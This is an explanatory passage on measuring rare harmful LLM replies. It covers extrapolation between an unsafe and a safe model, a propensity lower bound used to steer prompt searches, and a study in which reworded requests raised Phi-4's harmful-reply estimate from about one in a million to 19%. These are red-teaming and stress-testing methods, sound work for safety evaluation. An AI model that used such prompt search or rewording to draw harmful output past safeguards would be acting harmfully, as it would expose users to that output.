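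### Extrapolating between two models

The 2026 LessWrong post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* presents a method called Logit Path Extrapolation, which doesn't use importance weights. The title means 30 times fewer rollouts, or runs of the model. The method creates a series of intermediate models by mixing the scores that two models give to each possible next token. If one of the two models fails much more often, testers can count failures in the mixtures closest to it and extend the trend to the other model, whose failure rate they want to estimate.

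For example, suppose the failure rate is 10% when the unsafe model makes up 60% of the mixture, 1% when it makes up 40% and 0.1% when it makes up 20%. Each step towards the safe model cuts the rate tenfold, so the forecast for the safe model alone is 0.01%. No single reply can dominate this estimate as it can in importance sampling, but the forecast will be wrong if the trend changes in the range where testers see no failures.

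The post uses extrapolation to estimate how likely a failure is. It contrasts this method with Logit Diff Amplification, which helps testers find failures by exaggerating the difference between two models so that rare behaviours appear more often. Like the estimates from unsafe copies, the extrapolated estimate applies to the model's replies in a particular scenario.

### A lower bound for guiding a search

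Transluce's propensity bound, introduced in 2025, uses a second model to put a lower limit on how often the target model will show a behaviour. Suppose, for simplicity, that the second model always writes replies that show it. Let P(y) be the probability that the target gives reply y to a prompt, and let q(y) be the probability that the second model does. By importance sampling, the average of P(y)/q(y) over the second model's replies is the total probability that the target gives one of those replies. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

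ln(probability of the behaviour) ≥ average of [ln P(y) − ln q(y)].

Suppose the second model produces each of two replies showing the behaviour half the time, and the target gives them probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The target then shows the behaviour at least 1.01 times in 1,000. Dividing the target's probability for each reply by the second model's gives ratios of 2 in 1,000 and 2 in 100,000. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives a lower bound of 1 in 5,000, which is valid but about five times lower than the two replies' combined probability. If the second model produced the first reply 99% of the time, roughly in proportion to the target's probabilities, the bound would almost equal that combined probability.

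A lower bound is a suitable score for a search to maximise because the true frequency must be at least as high as the bound, apart from sampling error and mistakes by the judge. If a new prompt raises the bound from one in a million to 1 in 1,000, the target must show the behaviour in at least 1 in 1,000 replies, with the same caveats. An ordinary estimate of a rare event can jump because of one heavily weighted reply, and a search that selects high scores would keep selecting these overestimates. Averaging logarithms reduces the influence of extreme weights. The bound also distinguishes between prompts when the target has never shown the behaviour, so the search can favour those that come closer to producing it.

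For the same reason, the bound cannot show that a model is safe. A bound of one in a billion may mean that the behaviour is rare, but it can also result when the second model writes replies the target would never give and the target misbehaves in some other way.

### From one prompt to real use

Even an accurate estimate for one prompt can be far off for the same question in different words.

Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4, one of the five open models, had an estimated one-in-a-million chance, approximately, of giving a harmful reply to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the most effective rewrite, the estimate was 19%. If users sent all 26 versions equally often, and the other 24 rewrites were as safe as the original, the overall rate of harmful replies would be about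 0.7%. Testers who measured only the original wording would underestimate that rate by a factor of several thousand, even if their estimate for that wording was accurate.

Estimates for some prompts can help predict the risk on others. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewrites to forecast the highest failure probability among the rest, and the forecasts were fairly accurate. But they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request would have had versions in both groups, which makes the task easier than forecasting the risk on users' future requests.

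Testers with a log of real prompts could combine the two kinds of sampling by drawing prompts from the log at random, having an unsafe copy of the model answer each one, and averaging the reweighted results. Angell and colleagues propose a similar method for future work, using a model of ordinary users in place of a log.

This would help with failures that come from an unlucky reply to a common prompt. It would help little with the severe region S in the earlier example, because using the unsafe copy doesn't make the rare prompts in S more common in the log.
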